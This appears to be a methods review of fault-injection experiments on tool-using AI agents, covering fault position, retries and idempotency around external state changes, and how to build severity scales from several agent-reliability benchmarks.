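Wang, Xie and Huo (2026), in *TrajAudit*, built a program that reads the record of a failed coding run and identifies the step where the agent made its first decisive error. An error is decisive if replacing that one step, with everything before it unchanged, would have turned the failure into a success. They tested the program on 102 failed runs, averaging 51.7 steps, in each of which two people had marked the decisive step. To check these labels, the researchers corrected the marked step in 30 randomly chosen runs and let the agent continue, and all 30 succeeded.

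The auditor located the exact step in 19% to 26% of runs, depending on which language model it used, when the error fell in the first fifth of the run. It did so in 54% to 57% of runs when the error fell between 35% and 65% of the way through. When it was wrong, it named a step that was too late in 81% of cases, with an average delay of 14.5 steps. Wang's group explain that an early misunderstanding leaves no visible point at which correct work becomes incorrect. The auditor tends to name the step where the flawed plan first shows up in code or a tool result instead.

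An auditor has an easier job locating an error than an agent does mid-run, because the auditor knows that the run failed and can read the whole record. If the auditor still places early errors too late, an agent that notices something wrong at call 11 may also go back only part of the way. In the London trip, an agent that redoes its work from the seat reservation at call 8 would reserve a seat on the same wrong flight. This problem applies mostly to silent faults and flawed plans, because an error message shows where the fault occurred.

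### What changes along with position

Moving a fault from call 3 to call 10 changes at least five things at once.

| Property | Fault early in the run | Fault late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Calls left in the budget | Many | Few |
| Length of the history the model reads | Short | Long |
| Calls that depend on the faulty result | Often many | Few |
| Later results that could reveal the fault | Many | Few |
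| Commitment to the earlier course | Weak | Strong |

Four of the five factors make late faults harder to recover from. The exception is the number of dependent calls, which makes early faults harder to recover from but depends on the task as well as on the fault's position. If the agent checks the weather in London at call 3 and nothing else uses the answer, a wrong forecast does no more damage there than it would at call 11.

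A longer history probably makes an error harder to find. When Qi and colleagues asked seven language models to find the decisive error in failed runs, average accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Longer runs also contained more harmless errors that could be mistaken for the decisive one.

More results follow an early fault than a late one, but they help only if one of them contradicts the fault in time. The model's commitment to its earlier course includes both the text it has written and any purchases it has made, and the purchases create further problems.

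### A budget of 15 calls

The number of calls left is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose the London trip keeps its 12-call reference solution but the agent may use only 15 calls, so an agent that makes no mistakes has three to spare. Suppose also that the fault disappears once the agent repeats the call, that the agent has to redo everything from the faulty call onward, and that cancelling a ticket takes no extra calls.

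| Fault | Agent notices after | Calls left | Calls needed | Spare calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit, at call 3 | call 3 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Explicit, at call 10 | call 10 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Silent, at call 3 | call 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Silent, at call 3 | call 11 | 4 | 10 | −6 |
| Silent, at call 10 | call 11 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

An explicit fault uses one extra call and leaves two spare, wherever it occurs. A silent fault takes more calls to repair the longer it goes unnoticed. If the agent discovers after call 11 that the flights at call 3 were for the wrong day, it must repeat calls 3 to 11 and then send the email. That takes ten calls, and only four are left. Even if the agent can keep the hotel search and booking, it needs six. A silent fault at call 10, also discovered after call 11, needs only three.

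In general, suppose the reference solution has n calls and the budget is B. If the fault strikes at call f and the agent notices after call m, it has to repeat m − f + 1 calls. It can afford to repeat B − n. It can therefore finish only if

m − f + 1 ≤ B − n.

The position f matters here only through the delay m − f. With three spare calls, the agent has to notice the fault within two calls, wherever it occurs. Early faults can go unnoticed for longer because more of the run follows them.

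The choice of budget can therefore create or remove a difference between early and late faults. Suppose each later result gives the agent a 20% chance of noticing a silent fault. The chance that it notices in time to finish is then:

| Budget | Silent fault at call 3 | Silent fault at call 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 calls | 36% | 36% |
| 20 calls | 79% | 36% |
| 22 calls | 87% | 36% |

An experimenter who allowed 15 calls would find that the fault's position made no difference to recovery. With 22 calls, the same agent would seem much better at recovering from early faults than from late ones. Recovery from the late fault stays at 36% however many spare calls the agent has, because only two results follow the fault.

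Under these assumptions, an early fault is never harder to recover from than a late one. The early fault becomes harder if the agent can't repeat some of the later calls, or if it notices the problem but doesn't trace it back to call 3.

### Isolating the effect of position

To measure the effect of a fault's position, the experimenter has to place the same fault at several points in the same task and keep the other properties fixed or vary them separately. The London trip is a poor task for this because it uses a different tool at almost every call, so moving the fault also changes which tool fails and what depends on its result.

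A task with repeated calls works better for comparing early and late faults. Suppose the agent has to read the prices of eight hotels, one call each, and then book the cheapest. The experimenter can multiply the cheapest hotel's price by ten, so that an agent that believes the result books the wrong hotel. The experimenter can then reorder the list to put this hotel first, fourth or last, while keeping the tool, the fault and the consequence the same. The price calls only read data, so the fault always comes before any change to an outside system.

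To keep runs identical up to the fault, the experimenter can save a clean run for each order of the list, then continue it from just before the fault several times with the true price and several times with the wrong one. The history is still longer when the fault comes last, so to test the effect of length alone, the experimenter can add an unrelated exchange before the early fault to make up the difference. The agent's chances to notice the fault also need to be controlled, for example with a summary page that shows the true prices just before the booking, wherever the fault occurs.

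The true-price continuations are necessary because an agent that has already read seven prices correctly has fewer ways left to fail than one that has read none. In a hypothetical case, 80% of runs without a fault succeed from the first hotel onward and 95% from the last, and a fault at either point reduces the success rate to 60%. The late fault then lowers the success rate by 35 points and the early one by only 20. Lim and colleagues use a similar baseline, the success rate from just before the error, although their early and late errors came from different recorded runs.

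The comparison is fairer if every agent gets the same number of spare calls after the fault, meaning calls beyond those the reference solution still requires. Giving every agent the same total number of calls after the fault would be unfair, because an agent that has read one price has more work left than one that has read all eight. The experimenter can then run each fault position with two budgets, one with a few spare calls and one with enough to repeat the whole task. With three positions, this gives six conditions with a fault and six clean ones. If the gap between early and late faults changes with the budget, room to correct explains at least part of it. A gap that persists with plenty of spare calls must come from something else, such as the length of the history or the agent's commitment to its earlier course.

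Bang and colleagues have built much of what such an experiment needs, although they designed their method to study how well agents return to an earlier state. They start with successful runs by the agent under test, replay the same actions several times, and keep only runs that succeed every time. They then pick a step, let another policy push the run off course for a few steps, and check that the result is an error. An experimenter could move the chosen step along the same run to compare early and late faults, with the history before each fault taken from that run. However, the policy that causes the errors could produce a different kind of error at each step, so the experimenter would have to replace it with a fixed fault. Keeping only runs that replay reliably probably also favours simpler tasks.

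## Faults before, during and after a change to an outside system

Two faults on the same tool call can leave the outside world in different states. At call 9 of the London trip, the agent tries to pay for the flight, and any of three faults would give it the same timeout. The connection may fail before the airline receives the request, so nothing changes. It may fail after the airline charges the card but before it issues the ticket. Or the airline may charge the card and issue the ticket, but the confirmation gets lost on the way back, which engineers call a lost acknowledgment.

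### One timeout, four possible states

Besides these three cases, the airline may still be working on the request when the agent stops waiting for an answer.

| State of the airline's system | Result of a plain retry | What completes the booking correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing happened, and nothing will | One ticket | Pay again |
| The airline charged the card but issued no ticket | A second charge | Get a ticket for the existing charge |
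| The airline charged the card and issued the ticket | A second ticket | Look up the booking and move on |
| The airline is still processing the request | A second ticket, once the first request completes | Wait until the request must have finished, then look it up |

Some services remove the danger by accepting an idempotency key, a label the client attaches to a request. If the same label arrives twice, the service returns the first result instead of acting again. The agent can then retry in every row, but in the second row the retry works only if the service resumes the half-finished purchase where it stopped.

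Injecting only the fault in the first row won't distinguish a careful agent from a careless one, because retrying is always correct in that case. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) took a single decision made after a timeout and replayed it in three of these states, leaving out the half-finished purchase. In one condition, the prompt displayed a second, invalid key labeled "Candidate recovery key". Replaying GPT-5.6 Luna's 40 decisions from that condition gave 41 outcomes with exactly one effect and a completed recovery. Eleven of the 41 came from retries with the invalid key, which succeeded only because the original request had failed in that replay.

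An experiment that tests whether agents tell the states apart must return the same visible error in each. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, did this in a sandbox of six simulated services, where a timeout returns the same bytes whether or not the service carried out the request. The agents' first action after the timeout matched in 87% of paired cases that differed only in the hidden state, and in 82% of repeated runs with the same hidden state, so the error gave them no usable hint. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, also return the same server error in both cases, and they count two mistakes: repeating a change that had happened, and failing to repeat one that had not.

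When a lookup can show whether an action took effect, strong models mostly use it. In Li's sandbox, six frontier models told to do everything exactly once duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs with a lost acknowledgment. But when the original request took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it, they duplicated it in 56% of runs, because they looked, found nothing, and tried again before the first request went through. Checking first is not enough in this case unless the agent knows how long a request can stay in progress.

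### How UndoBench places its faults

UndoBench, from Sah and colleagues, is the benchmark that compares these moments in the most detail. It has 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases, messaging and cloud services. The researchers used 14 for development and 10 for validation, and held out 12 for the final tests. They ran each test workflow in pairs with the same random seed, one run without a fault and one with a single fault, and computed the conditional recovery rate.

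Two programs score each run. One inspects the final state of the databases, code repositories and other systems. The other reads a log of every tool call, which records whether the call changed an outside system and whether the agent received the response. A run has a duplicate effect if it changed a target more often than the task required. Such a run doesn't count as a recovery, even if the final state looks right. For example, a run that pays the airline twice fails even though the traveller has a ticket.

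UndoBench names five boundaries at which a fault can strike:

- before the change starts;
- during the change;
- after the change but before the agent receives confirmation;
- after confirmation but before the agent's program has saved its progress;
- during an action meant to undo an earlier change.

Sah and colleagues tested the first three. They could not reproduce the fourth faithfully in their test program, and they left the fifth for later work.

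The experiments also compared several fixed methods for the agent's program to respond to an error. Naive retry resends the failed call up to three times after any error, with growing delays. The idempotency method adds a key to every call that changes something, which helps only where the service honours keys. A third method keeps a local journal of its calls but cannot query the outside system, and it scored almost the same as naive retry. Verify-before-retry looks up the failed call's outcome before resending it, where a lookup exists.

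### Recovery at three boundaries

With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, naive retry recovered 78.44% of the runs with a fault before the change and 21.48% of those with a lost acknowledgment. The rates were nearly the same, 79.00% and 21.67%, when Sah and colleagues counted only the 743 pairs whose clean run succeeded in both experiments. All four methods recovered 77% to 79% of the runs with a fault before the change, as one would expect if retrying is safe at that point.

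Only four of the 12 workflows allow a realistic fault partway through a change. On those four, the results were:

| Method | Before the change | During the change | After the change, confirmation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive retry | 77.17% | 0.00% | 43.13% |
| Idempotency keys, where honoured | 77.42% | 0.00% | 45.98% |
| Verify before retry | 76.92% | 25.89% | 75.00% |

Naive retry recovers from lost acknowledgments twice as often on these four workflows as on the full set of 12, because three of the four tolerate a repeated request. The database rejects a request to create a table that already exists, Git rejects a duplicate tag, and repeating the cloud service's traffic switch sets the same value again.

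In the main study, which used two small Llama models, naive retry recovered 0% of runs on five workflows, 100% on three, and between 40% and 65% on three more. The twelfth workflow never succeeded, even without a fault. The overall recovery rate therefore depends largely on the choice of services, and the same agent would have a higher rate on a benchmark with more services that reject repeated requests.

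Sah and colleagues confirmed the role of the services by giving all 12 workflows server-side deduplication, so every service recognised a repeated key. With Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, recovery from lost acknowledgments rose from 33.20% with ordinary key support to 97.24%, and no run had a duplicate effect. In 17 of the 21 remaining failures, the hosted model returned an error or an unusable response before the first tool call. In the other four, the model produced a malformed request later in the task, after the service had suppressed the duplicate.

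The 21.48% is also weak evidence of what the models would choose to do, because a fixed rule made the retries. Under that rule, 65.62% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs had a duplicate effect. In Li's sandbox, where the model itself decided, Gemini 3.8 Flash duplicated 14% of the changes whose outcome an immediate lookup could reveal. The two sandboxes have different services and instructions, so the gap between 14% and 65.62% doesn't isolate the rule's effect. But Li also tested automatic retries on four models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, and the retries cut the share of runs that did every action exactly once from 72% to 50%. An experimenter who wants to measure a model's judgment has to turn off automatic retries, because otherwise the retry layer acts before the model sees the error.

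The success of verify-before-retry after a lost acknowledgment needs similar caution. The method scored 100% on each of the 11 workflows that could be scored, according to a per-workflow listing apparently from the Llama runs. On four of these, a lookup showed that the change had happened. The other seven had no lookup available, so the method did not retry. Not retrying was always right in this experiment because every fault came after the change. If the fault came before the change, not retrying would leave the subscription unpaid or the alert unsent.

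Yet verify-before-retry recovered 77.34% of the runs with a fault before the change, which it could hardly have done without retrying. The two faults therefore probably looked different to the program. UndoBench gives connection timeouts and failed address lookups as examples of faults before the change, and a failed address lookup shows that no request arrived. A fairer test would inject the same error before and after the change, as Li did.

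### The partial changes that no method repaired

The 25.89% in the middle column comes entirely from one workflow.

| Workflow | Naive retry | Verify before retry | What happened when the method checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching a cloud service to a new version | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 | It found the new version already running and went on to switch the traffic |
| Changing a database's structure | 0 of 70 | 0 of 69 | The partly created table did not match the database's catalogue |
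| Copying a file between storage areas | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | The lookup did not show the unfinished upload, so it sent the file again |
| Tagging a software release in Git | 0 of 80 | 0 of 80 | A leftover lock file made Git's commands fail |

For the cloud service, the 80 recoveries show that recovery was possible, so naive retry's 0 of 80 is a failure of the method. Sah and colleagues show no working recovery for the other three workflows. They conclude that observing the problem is not enough "without admissible repair actions", which suggests that the agent may have lacked the tools to finish. For example, a software engineer would normally delete a stale lock file, but an agent needs a tool that allows it.

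The methods could therefore have scored 0% on those three workflows because they missed an available repair, or because no permitted sequence of calls could have completed the task. If no such sequence existed for any of the three, verify-before-retry's score on solvable tasks is 100%, not 25.89%. Naive retry would still score 0%, but on only one workflow. Until someone demonstrates a repair from each broken state, the figures can't support the claim that agents are bad at recovering from partial changes.

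An agent that stopped and reported the problem would have caused no duplicate effects, so they are informative either way. Naive retry produced them in 82.50% of the runs with a partial change, and verify-before-retry produced them in 54.37%.

Some partial changes are easier to handle. In Li's sandbox, a batch write to a database can time out after only the first half of the rows has been written. The agent can then read which rows exist and send only the missing ones. Four models working without extra safeguards duplicated rows in 25% of these runs. Adding a layer that checked before each retry reduced this to zero.

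### How far the UndoBench figures carry

Sah and colleagues ran 20 seeds for each combination of model, method and workflow, for thousands of runs in total, but used only 12 distinct test workflows. Running more seeds narrows the uncertainty about each workflow without reducing the uncertainty that comes from testing so few. The intervals are wide because most workflows score close to 0% or 100%. Under naive retry after a lost acknowledgment, the 95% interval is 3% to 44% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 0% to 50% for GLM-5.2. The gap between faults before the change and lost acknowledgments is better established, at 57 points with an interval of 28 to 85. The 11.73-point advantage of ordinary idempotency keys over naive retry just misses significance after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.053).

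The researchers fixed their main comparison in advance, but they added verify-before-retry after seeing results, so its scores are exploratory. They injected exactly one fault per run, so they did not test what happens if the lookup fails after the payment times out.

Hosted models don't guarantee the same output for the same seed, so paired clean and faulted runs could differ even before the fault. Sah and colleagues checked for this by comparing the prompts in each pair up to the fault. The prompts were identical in all 3,028 pairs with a successful clean run and a fault before the change, in all 1,242 such pairs with a fault during it, and in all 762 with deduplication on every service. The paper does not report this check for the lost-acknowledgment runs behind the 21.48%, the lower score in the comparison, but early differences between paired runs are unlikely to explain a 57-point gap.

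### Preventing a duplicate and knowing the outcome

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* tests how the program that runs the tools handles faults at the same boundaries. Xu collected 96 responses from two models on 24 constructed cases and replayed the proposed actions under injected faults, so the models never reacted to the faults. Replaying gives every configuration the same inputs, but the results measure the surrounding software, not an agent's recovery rate.

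Some of Xu's faults crash the program before the outside system acts. Others occur after the system acts, and either lose or delay its response or crash the program before it can record that the action is complete. This last kind resembles the fourth UndoBench boundary, which Sah and colleagues named but could not test. None of Xu's faults occurs partway through a change, so the study can't help explain the 0%.

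The two studies agree on duplicates. When the response was lost or delayed, the simpler configurations repeated the action in 66 of 100 trials, while the full system, which uses keys that the target honours, repeated none. The repeats occurred in every trial that added an alert or updated a ticket. The other 34 trials asked the target to move a case from one state to another, and the target rejected the second request because the case had already moved, much as Git rejects a duplicate tag.

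The results from UndoBench and Xu seem to conflict on whether deduplication is enough. In UndoBench, deduplication brought recovery to 97.24%. Xu kept the keys and the log of actions but switched off reconciliation, the step in which the program queries the target to find out what happened. There were still no duplicates, but in the Linux runs all 100 trials with a lost or delayed response ended with the outcome unknown, and none recovered. With reconciliation on, all 100 recovered.

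The difference lies in what each program does after the error. UndoBench's program sends the call again under the same key and gets confirmation from the service that the change is done. Xu's program reports an unfinished action as ambiguous and does not send it again, so it can't determine the outcome without reconciliation. Deduplication makes a retry safe, but the program still has to retry or check to find out what happened. An agent that sends the flight payment under a key and then stops at the timeout avoids a double charge but still can't tell the traveller whether there is a ticket.

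Xu's evidence is narrow. Xu wrote the program, the target and the scoring, the work has not been peer reviewed, and the 100 lost-response trials reuse 12 cases. Xu added those trials after the original ones failed to record whether the response had been lost or delayed. Still, the difference between having reconciliation on and off is hard to attribute to chance, because it was the same in every observed pair on both Windows and Linux.

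## Building a severity scale

A dropped request and a lost acknowledgment can reach the agent as the same timeout, because they differ only in the airline's system. Experimenters can also vary a fault from mild to heavy while keeping it at the same point in the run. They call the result a severity scale, but across studies "severity" refers to four different quantities.

| Quantity | Mild version in the London trip | Heavy version |
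|---|---|---|
| Frequency: how often faults occur | One call in twenty fails | Every second call fails |
| Magnitude: how far a result is from the truth | The hotel tool reports 114 pounds a night instead of 120 | It reports 12 |
| Duration: how long the fault lasts | The flight search fails once | It stays down for the whole run |
| Visibility: whether the agent sees an error | The search returns "Gateway Timeout" | It returns flights for the wrong day |

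No single number can represent all four. A price that is 25% wrong and a search that fails three times have no common unit, and a timeout has no magnitude because it returns no value. The quantities also interact. For example, a fault's duration matters much more if the agent can see the fault.

### Frequency

The simplest severity scale is the per-call fault rate. Gupta's ReliabilityBench used rates of 0 and 0.2, AgentCE-Bench used 0, 0.1 and 0.3, and Suresh Babu and Agrawal used six rates from 0 to 0.5. The same rate puts more faults into longer runs, so a rate of 0.2 is not equally severe across these studies.

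Suresh Babu and Agrawal compared several ways of responding to faults. In their main experiment, a program worked through the tasks without a live model, so the results reflect recovery rules, not an agent's judgment. The random seeds seem to depend on the method, so the faults probably matched across methods only on average.

| Method | Success at rates 0 to 0.3 | Success at rates 0.4 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
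| Fixed sequence with no recovery | 80.4% | 49.3% |
| Retry the failed call | 98.4% | 86.7% |
| Plan again from the start | 98.2% | 85.2% |
| Diagnose the fault and choose a matching repair | 99.6% | 97.3% |

The fixed sequence never succeeded in a run where a fault fired, so its success rate is the share of runs with no fault. In the milder range, only about 20% of runs had a fault, partly because a quarter of the runs had a fault rate of zero. Retrying failed in 1.6% of all runs in that range, or about 8% of the runs with a fault, assuming faults were as frequent for retrying as for the fixed sequence. In the heavier range, about 51% of runs had a fault, and retrying failed in about 26% of those.

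Raising the fault rate therefore exposed more runs to a fault and made each fault harder to get past, because a retry is another call that can fail. At a rate of 0.5, half of the first retries fail, so a scale based on fault frequency partly measures fault duration. The milder levels also hide differences between methods. Diagnosing the fault beat plain retrying by only 1.2 points there across all runs, but among runs with a fault, diagnosing failed about 2% of the time and plain retrying about 8%.

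Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar sweep with live models in *BENCH2ROBUST*. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on 402 online-retail customer-service tasks and varied the share of tool calls left undisturbed from 60% to 95%. They also tested a version they had trained on runs with faults, whose prompt listed how often the agent had recovered from each tool's errors and which tools could replace that tool.

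| Calls left undisturbed | Original model | Trained model with recovery notes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.3% | 63.9% | −0.4 |
| 95% | 53.2% | 62.2% | 9.0 |
| 90% | 49.0% | 61.4% | 12.4 |
| 80% | 35.3% | 56.0% | 20.7 |
| 60% | 21.6% | 43.8% | 22.2 |

The first row averages five repetitions and each of the others comes from one, so differences of two or three points between rows may be chance, but the trend in the last column is much larger. Testing only at the 95% level would make the training and notes look less than half as useful as testing only at the 60% level would.

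Chen and colleagues describe the 60% level as a deliberately severe stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail. They limited each run to five random faults, with no more than two in a row on the same tool. At a fault rate of 40%, a run of 12 calls would have six or more faults about a third of the time, so the limit removes some faults from the heaviest level and brings it closer to the next-heaviest.

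Raising the limits at the 60% level from three faults with no repeats to seven faults with up to three in a row barely changed the original model's success rate, which went from 23.9% to 21.9%, but lowered the trained model's from 52.2% to 41.8%. The original model was probably already failing almost every task that the extra faults could spoil. The trained model's drop could come from more faults or from longer ones, because the change allowed both.

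### Magnitude

A magnitude scale changes how badly a fault distorts what the agent receives. Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ToolRobustBench*, give the most detailed recipe for building one. Their tasks each need a single tool call. In one, the user asks for a metro route from a hotel to an exhibition centre, and the right answer is a record showing 9 km and 22 minutes. They alter these tasks in 14 ways, at three levels each, in the following steps:

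1. They give every basic alteration a strength score for how much information it degrades. Replacing the name of a weather tool with another readable name gets a low score, and replacing it with something like an internal code gets a higher one.
2. They build the levels by stacking. The light level uses one weak alteration. The medium level uses a stronger one, or the light one with an addition that amplifies it. The heavy level uses the strongest, often the medium version with further additions.
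3. They add up the scores for each level. For altered tool names and descriptions, they also measure how much of the original text survives and how similar the tool has become to its neighbours.
4. A program checks the totals before any model sees the tasks. The light total must be above zero, the medium total above the light one and the heavy total above the medium one. If any check fails, the program stops with an error and produces no test items.

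The check catches construction mistakes, such as a "medium" version that is no stronger than the light one. It can't confirm that the scores are right, because the researchers assigned them.

Zheng and colleagues ran seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 mini and two Gemini 2.5 models, for a total of 15,456 test items. Average success was 0.979 without alterations, 0.869 at the light level, 0.724 at medium and 0.491 at heavy. The pattern is more varied when their results are averaged separately for each model and each thing altered.

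| Altered item | No alteration | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool names and descriptions | 99.4% | 99.5% | 91.9% | 84.1% |
| The user's request | 98.8% | 95.8% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| The result the tool returns | 95.5% | 62.0% | 52.8% | 21.6% |
| The state of the service, such as a timeout | 97.9% | 95.4% | 60.3% | 50.6% |

Only the last two rows involve faults in a tool call, while the other two change what the model reads before it makes any call. Average success across the last two rows is about 76% at the light level, 56% at medium and 34% at heavy, which is lower than the published averages at every level.

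The labels also can't be compared across rows, because the program checks the order of levels only within one kind of alteration. A light alteration to the tool's result did more damage than a heavy alteration to the tool's name. Some heavy alterations may also make the task impossible, rather than harder, by removing information the model needs to answer.

These success rates differ from the recovery rates in earlier sections because the model has to interpret the altered result and can't call another tool to check it. By contrast, an agent on the London trip that doubts a hotel price can look it up again.

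### Why a heavier fault can be easier

Zheng and colleagues found that accuracy did not always fall as the level rose. In the fourth row of the table, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded on 43.1% of the medium items and 55.6% of the heavy ones. The other six models did worse on average at the heavy level, but the researchers found other reversals among individual kinds of alteration.

A milder fault may be harder for a model to handle because of what the model has to decide. In these items, it must report whether the call succeeded, what kind of failure occurred, whether a retry makes sense, and which result to keep. A heavy fault may state plainly that the service has failed, which is easy to classify. A milder one may mix an old cached value with fragments of a new one, and the model has to work out which to trust. Across all seven models, the answer on whether to retry was right 94.9% of the time,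 but the choice of which result to keep was right only 73.8% of the time. The heavier faults scored higher on strength but were also more visible, so the scale changed both strength and visibility at once.

The same thing can happen when an experimenter changes only one number. Suppose the hotel tool reports too low a price for a room that really costs 120 pounds. A larger error is more likely to take the trip over the 900-euro limit if the agent believes it, but the agent is also more likely to notice it. If noticing always leads to a repair, the chance that the fault spoils the trip is

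h × (1 − d),

where h is the chance that the error spoils the trip if the agent believes it, and d is the chance that the agent notices. With invented but plausible values:

| Reported price | h | d | Chance of a spoiled trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 114 pounds | 10% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 90 pounds | 60% | 20% | 48% |
| 12 pounds | 100% | 75% | 25% |

The middle error causes the most failures because it is large enough to affect the result but small enough for the agent to believe. An experimenter who expected failures to rise steadily with severity might conclude that something was wrong with the levels, even though their order correctly describes what the tool returned.

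### Duration and visibility

ToolMaze, by Zhu and colleagues, crosses two levels of duration (transient and permanent) with two levels of visibility (explicit and silent). For the silent faults, language models generated responses containing one of a list of fault types, such as a physical impossibility, an internal contradiction, missing fields or dates in an impossible order. The table repeats the paper's average recovery rates under the prompt that warned of tool failures and adds the gaps between them. The figures for silent faults come from subtracting the published gaps.

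| | Explicit | Silent | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.44% | 27.69% | 53.75 |
| Permanent | 38.12% | 17.58% | 20.54 |
| Gap in points | 43.32 | 10.11 | |

Making an explicit fault permanent lowered performance by 43 points, but making a silent fault permanent lowered it by only 10. An agent that accepts a wrong result has no reason to retry, so it hardly matters whether a retry would have worked. This interaction is the main reason one number can't represent both duration and visibility.

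Zhu and colleagues attribute the smaller gap for permanent faults to a floor effect. Models recovered from only 38.12% of the explicit ones, so recovery had less room to fall when the faults were silent. This probably explains much of the difference, but not all of it. For transient faults, recovery was about two thirds lower when the faults were silent. The same proportional drop for permanent faults would have left recovery at about 13%, but it was almost 18%.

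The results also depend on the prompt. With a silent transient fault, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 5.75% of tasks under the standard prompt, which doesn't mention tool failures, and 27.75% with the warning. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the rates were 6.75% and 43.25%. Without the warning, both models were so close to zero that comparing them at this level would have been little help in judging which handles silent faults better.

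Kraishan found no such benefit from a shorter instruction. He added one line to the system prompt asking the model to check briefly whether each result was what it expected. In a test on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, detection of silent faults was 60.6% without the line and 59.6% with it. Zhu's longer warning describes what a usable result should look like and includes instructions for when no tool works. The studies also measured different outcomes, with Kraishan measuring detection and Zhu measuring completed tasks. An experimenter should therefore keep the prompt fixed across a severity scale and report its wording.

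Kraishan scored detection separately from recovery, so his detection rates give the clearest measure of visibility alone. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit fault, 58.8% of runs with a silent fault, and 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the tool call had succeeded. Explicit faults therefore raised the rate by 64.5 percentage points over the fault-free baseline, and silent faults raised it by 32.0.

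Kraishan's three explicit faults require different repairs. A timeout needs a retry, a missing tool needs a new plan, and a renamed parameter needs a corrected request. Yet their detection rates were nearly the same, at 91.6%, 91.2% and 91.2%. Detection therefore seems to depend much more on whether there is an error message than on what the agent has to do next. The rate for silent faults is less certain, with a 95% interval from 45.7% to 71.2%, and it applies to numbers changed by 20% to 60%. Chen and colleagues changed numbers by 10% to 25%, and smaller changes are presumably harder to notice.

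### When silent faults look milder

Chen and colleagues found that explicit faults were more severe than silent ones for the original Qwen3-4B model, so silent faults do not belong above explicit ones on every severity scale.

| Fault | Success |
|---|---|
| Explicit: server error | 6.2% |
| Explicit: timeout | 12.4% |
| Explicit: rate limit | 15.2% |
| Silent: missing data | 20.6% |
| Silent: outdated data | 28.9% |
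| Silent: wrong value | 33.8% |

The other three explicit faults fell between 11.5% and 14.9%. The likely reason is how the faults work in this study. An explicit fault stops the call from running, so a request to cancel an order has no effect until the agent repeats it. A silent fault lets the call run normally and alters only what the agent sees. If the agent cancels the right order and then reads a wrong refund amount, the order is still cancelled and the task can still pass.

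Kraishan's results are consistent with this. Agents missed 41% of the silent faults but recovered from silent faults about as often as from timeouts. His recovery measure is based on the final state of the outside systems, so it ignores a wrong number that the agent only passes on to the user. Silent faults are therefore harder to detect, but how much they appear to reduce task success depends on what the study counts as success.

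Explicit and silent faults also differ in more than visibility, because an explicit fault withholds the result while a silent one supplies a false result. To isolate visibility, an experimenter has to keep the damage the same and change only the signal. For the London trip, the hotel tool could return 90 pounds in both versions, with a note in one that the price may be out of date. Or it could return no price in both, once as an error message and once as an empty field. Neither Zhu's group nor Kraishan made this comparison, so their gaps between explicit and silent faults measure the combined effect of a missing error message and a believable false result.

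### Choosing the levels

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by starting from one reference fault and changing one quantity at a time. On the London trip, the reference could be one silent 25% error in the hotel price that lasts for one call. With three levels for each of the four quantities, testing every combination takes 81 conditions, while changing one quantity at a time takes nine: the reference, plus two more levels for each quantity.

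Varying one quantity at a time can't reveal interactions like the one in ToolMaze. There, a permanent fault would appear to lower performance by 43 points if duration were varied only for explicit faults, but by 10 if it were varied only for silent faults. It is therefore worth crossing duration with visibility, using at least two levels of each, and leaving the other quantities at their reference values.

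The experimenter should then order the levels by what the fault does to the agent's inputs, and write the order down before running any model:

- For frequency, the number of faults that fire in a run is a better measure than the rate, because it doesn't depend on the length of the run.
- For magnitude, the experimenter can use the percentage error in a number, or the share of fields removed from a record.
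- For duration, the number of failing calls in a row allows levels between ToolMaze's two, such as one call, three calls and the whole run. If the program that runs the tools retries automatically, the experimenter has to turn that off or choose levels that outlast it, or the agent may never see the shorter faults.
- For visibility, the levels can run from a clear error message, through a vague one and an empty result, to a plausible wrong value.

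A program can check the order of the levels, as Zheng's group did. This takes no judgment about how strong each alteration is when the levels are percentages or counts. Visibility still requires some judgment, so two people could rank those levels separately to see whether they agree.

A small pilot, on tasks not used in the main experiment, shows whether the levels are in a useful range. If a model succeeds on 97% of runs at the mild level and 95% at the middle one, both levels are too close to the ceiling to distinguish a good agent from an excellent one. If it succeeds on 3% at the heavy level, every other model may be near the floor too. The experimenter can adjust the levels, for example by changing the price error from 5% to 15%, and settle them before the main runs. The pilot should include both a weak model and a strong one, since a level that is near the floor for Qwen3-4B may be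 informative for a larger model.

Using a pilot to choose the range of severities is different from using failure rates to order the faults. Suppose an experimenter tests seven models, sorts the faults by how often the models failed, and labels the top third "heavy". Models then do worse on heavy faults by definition. With few runs per fault, some faults will also reach the heavy group by chance and look milder in a repeat. The sorting would also hide real findings. If most models handled a strong fault better than a weaker one because the strong fault came with a plain error message, the strong fault would get the milder label and the results would not show the reversal.

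A researcher who wants levels of known difficulty, for example to compare agents on faults that are neither trivial nor hopeless, can measure difficulty on one group of models and test a different group. The researcher can then call the scale "difficulty" instead of "severity". The scale will still apply only to models like those in the first group, and it may need revising when stronger models appear.

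The results should give each model's success rate at every level. Zheng and colleagues also average each model's results over the light, medium and heavy levels, but that average would fall if the heavy level were slightly heavier, even with the same models. In the sweep by Chen's group, the trained model's advantage ranged from 9 to 22 points, and a reader who knows how often their own tools fail can pick the row that applies.

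## One fault or several in the same run

An experimenter can make a run harder by making its fault more severe or by adding a second one. UndoBench has only one fault per run, and Sah and colleagues leave concurrent and cascading faults to later work.

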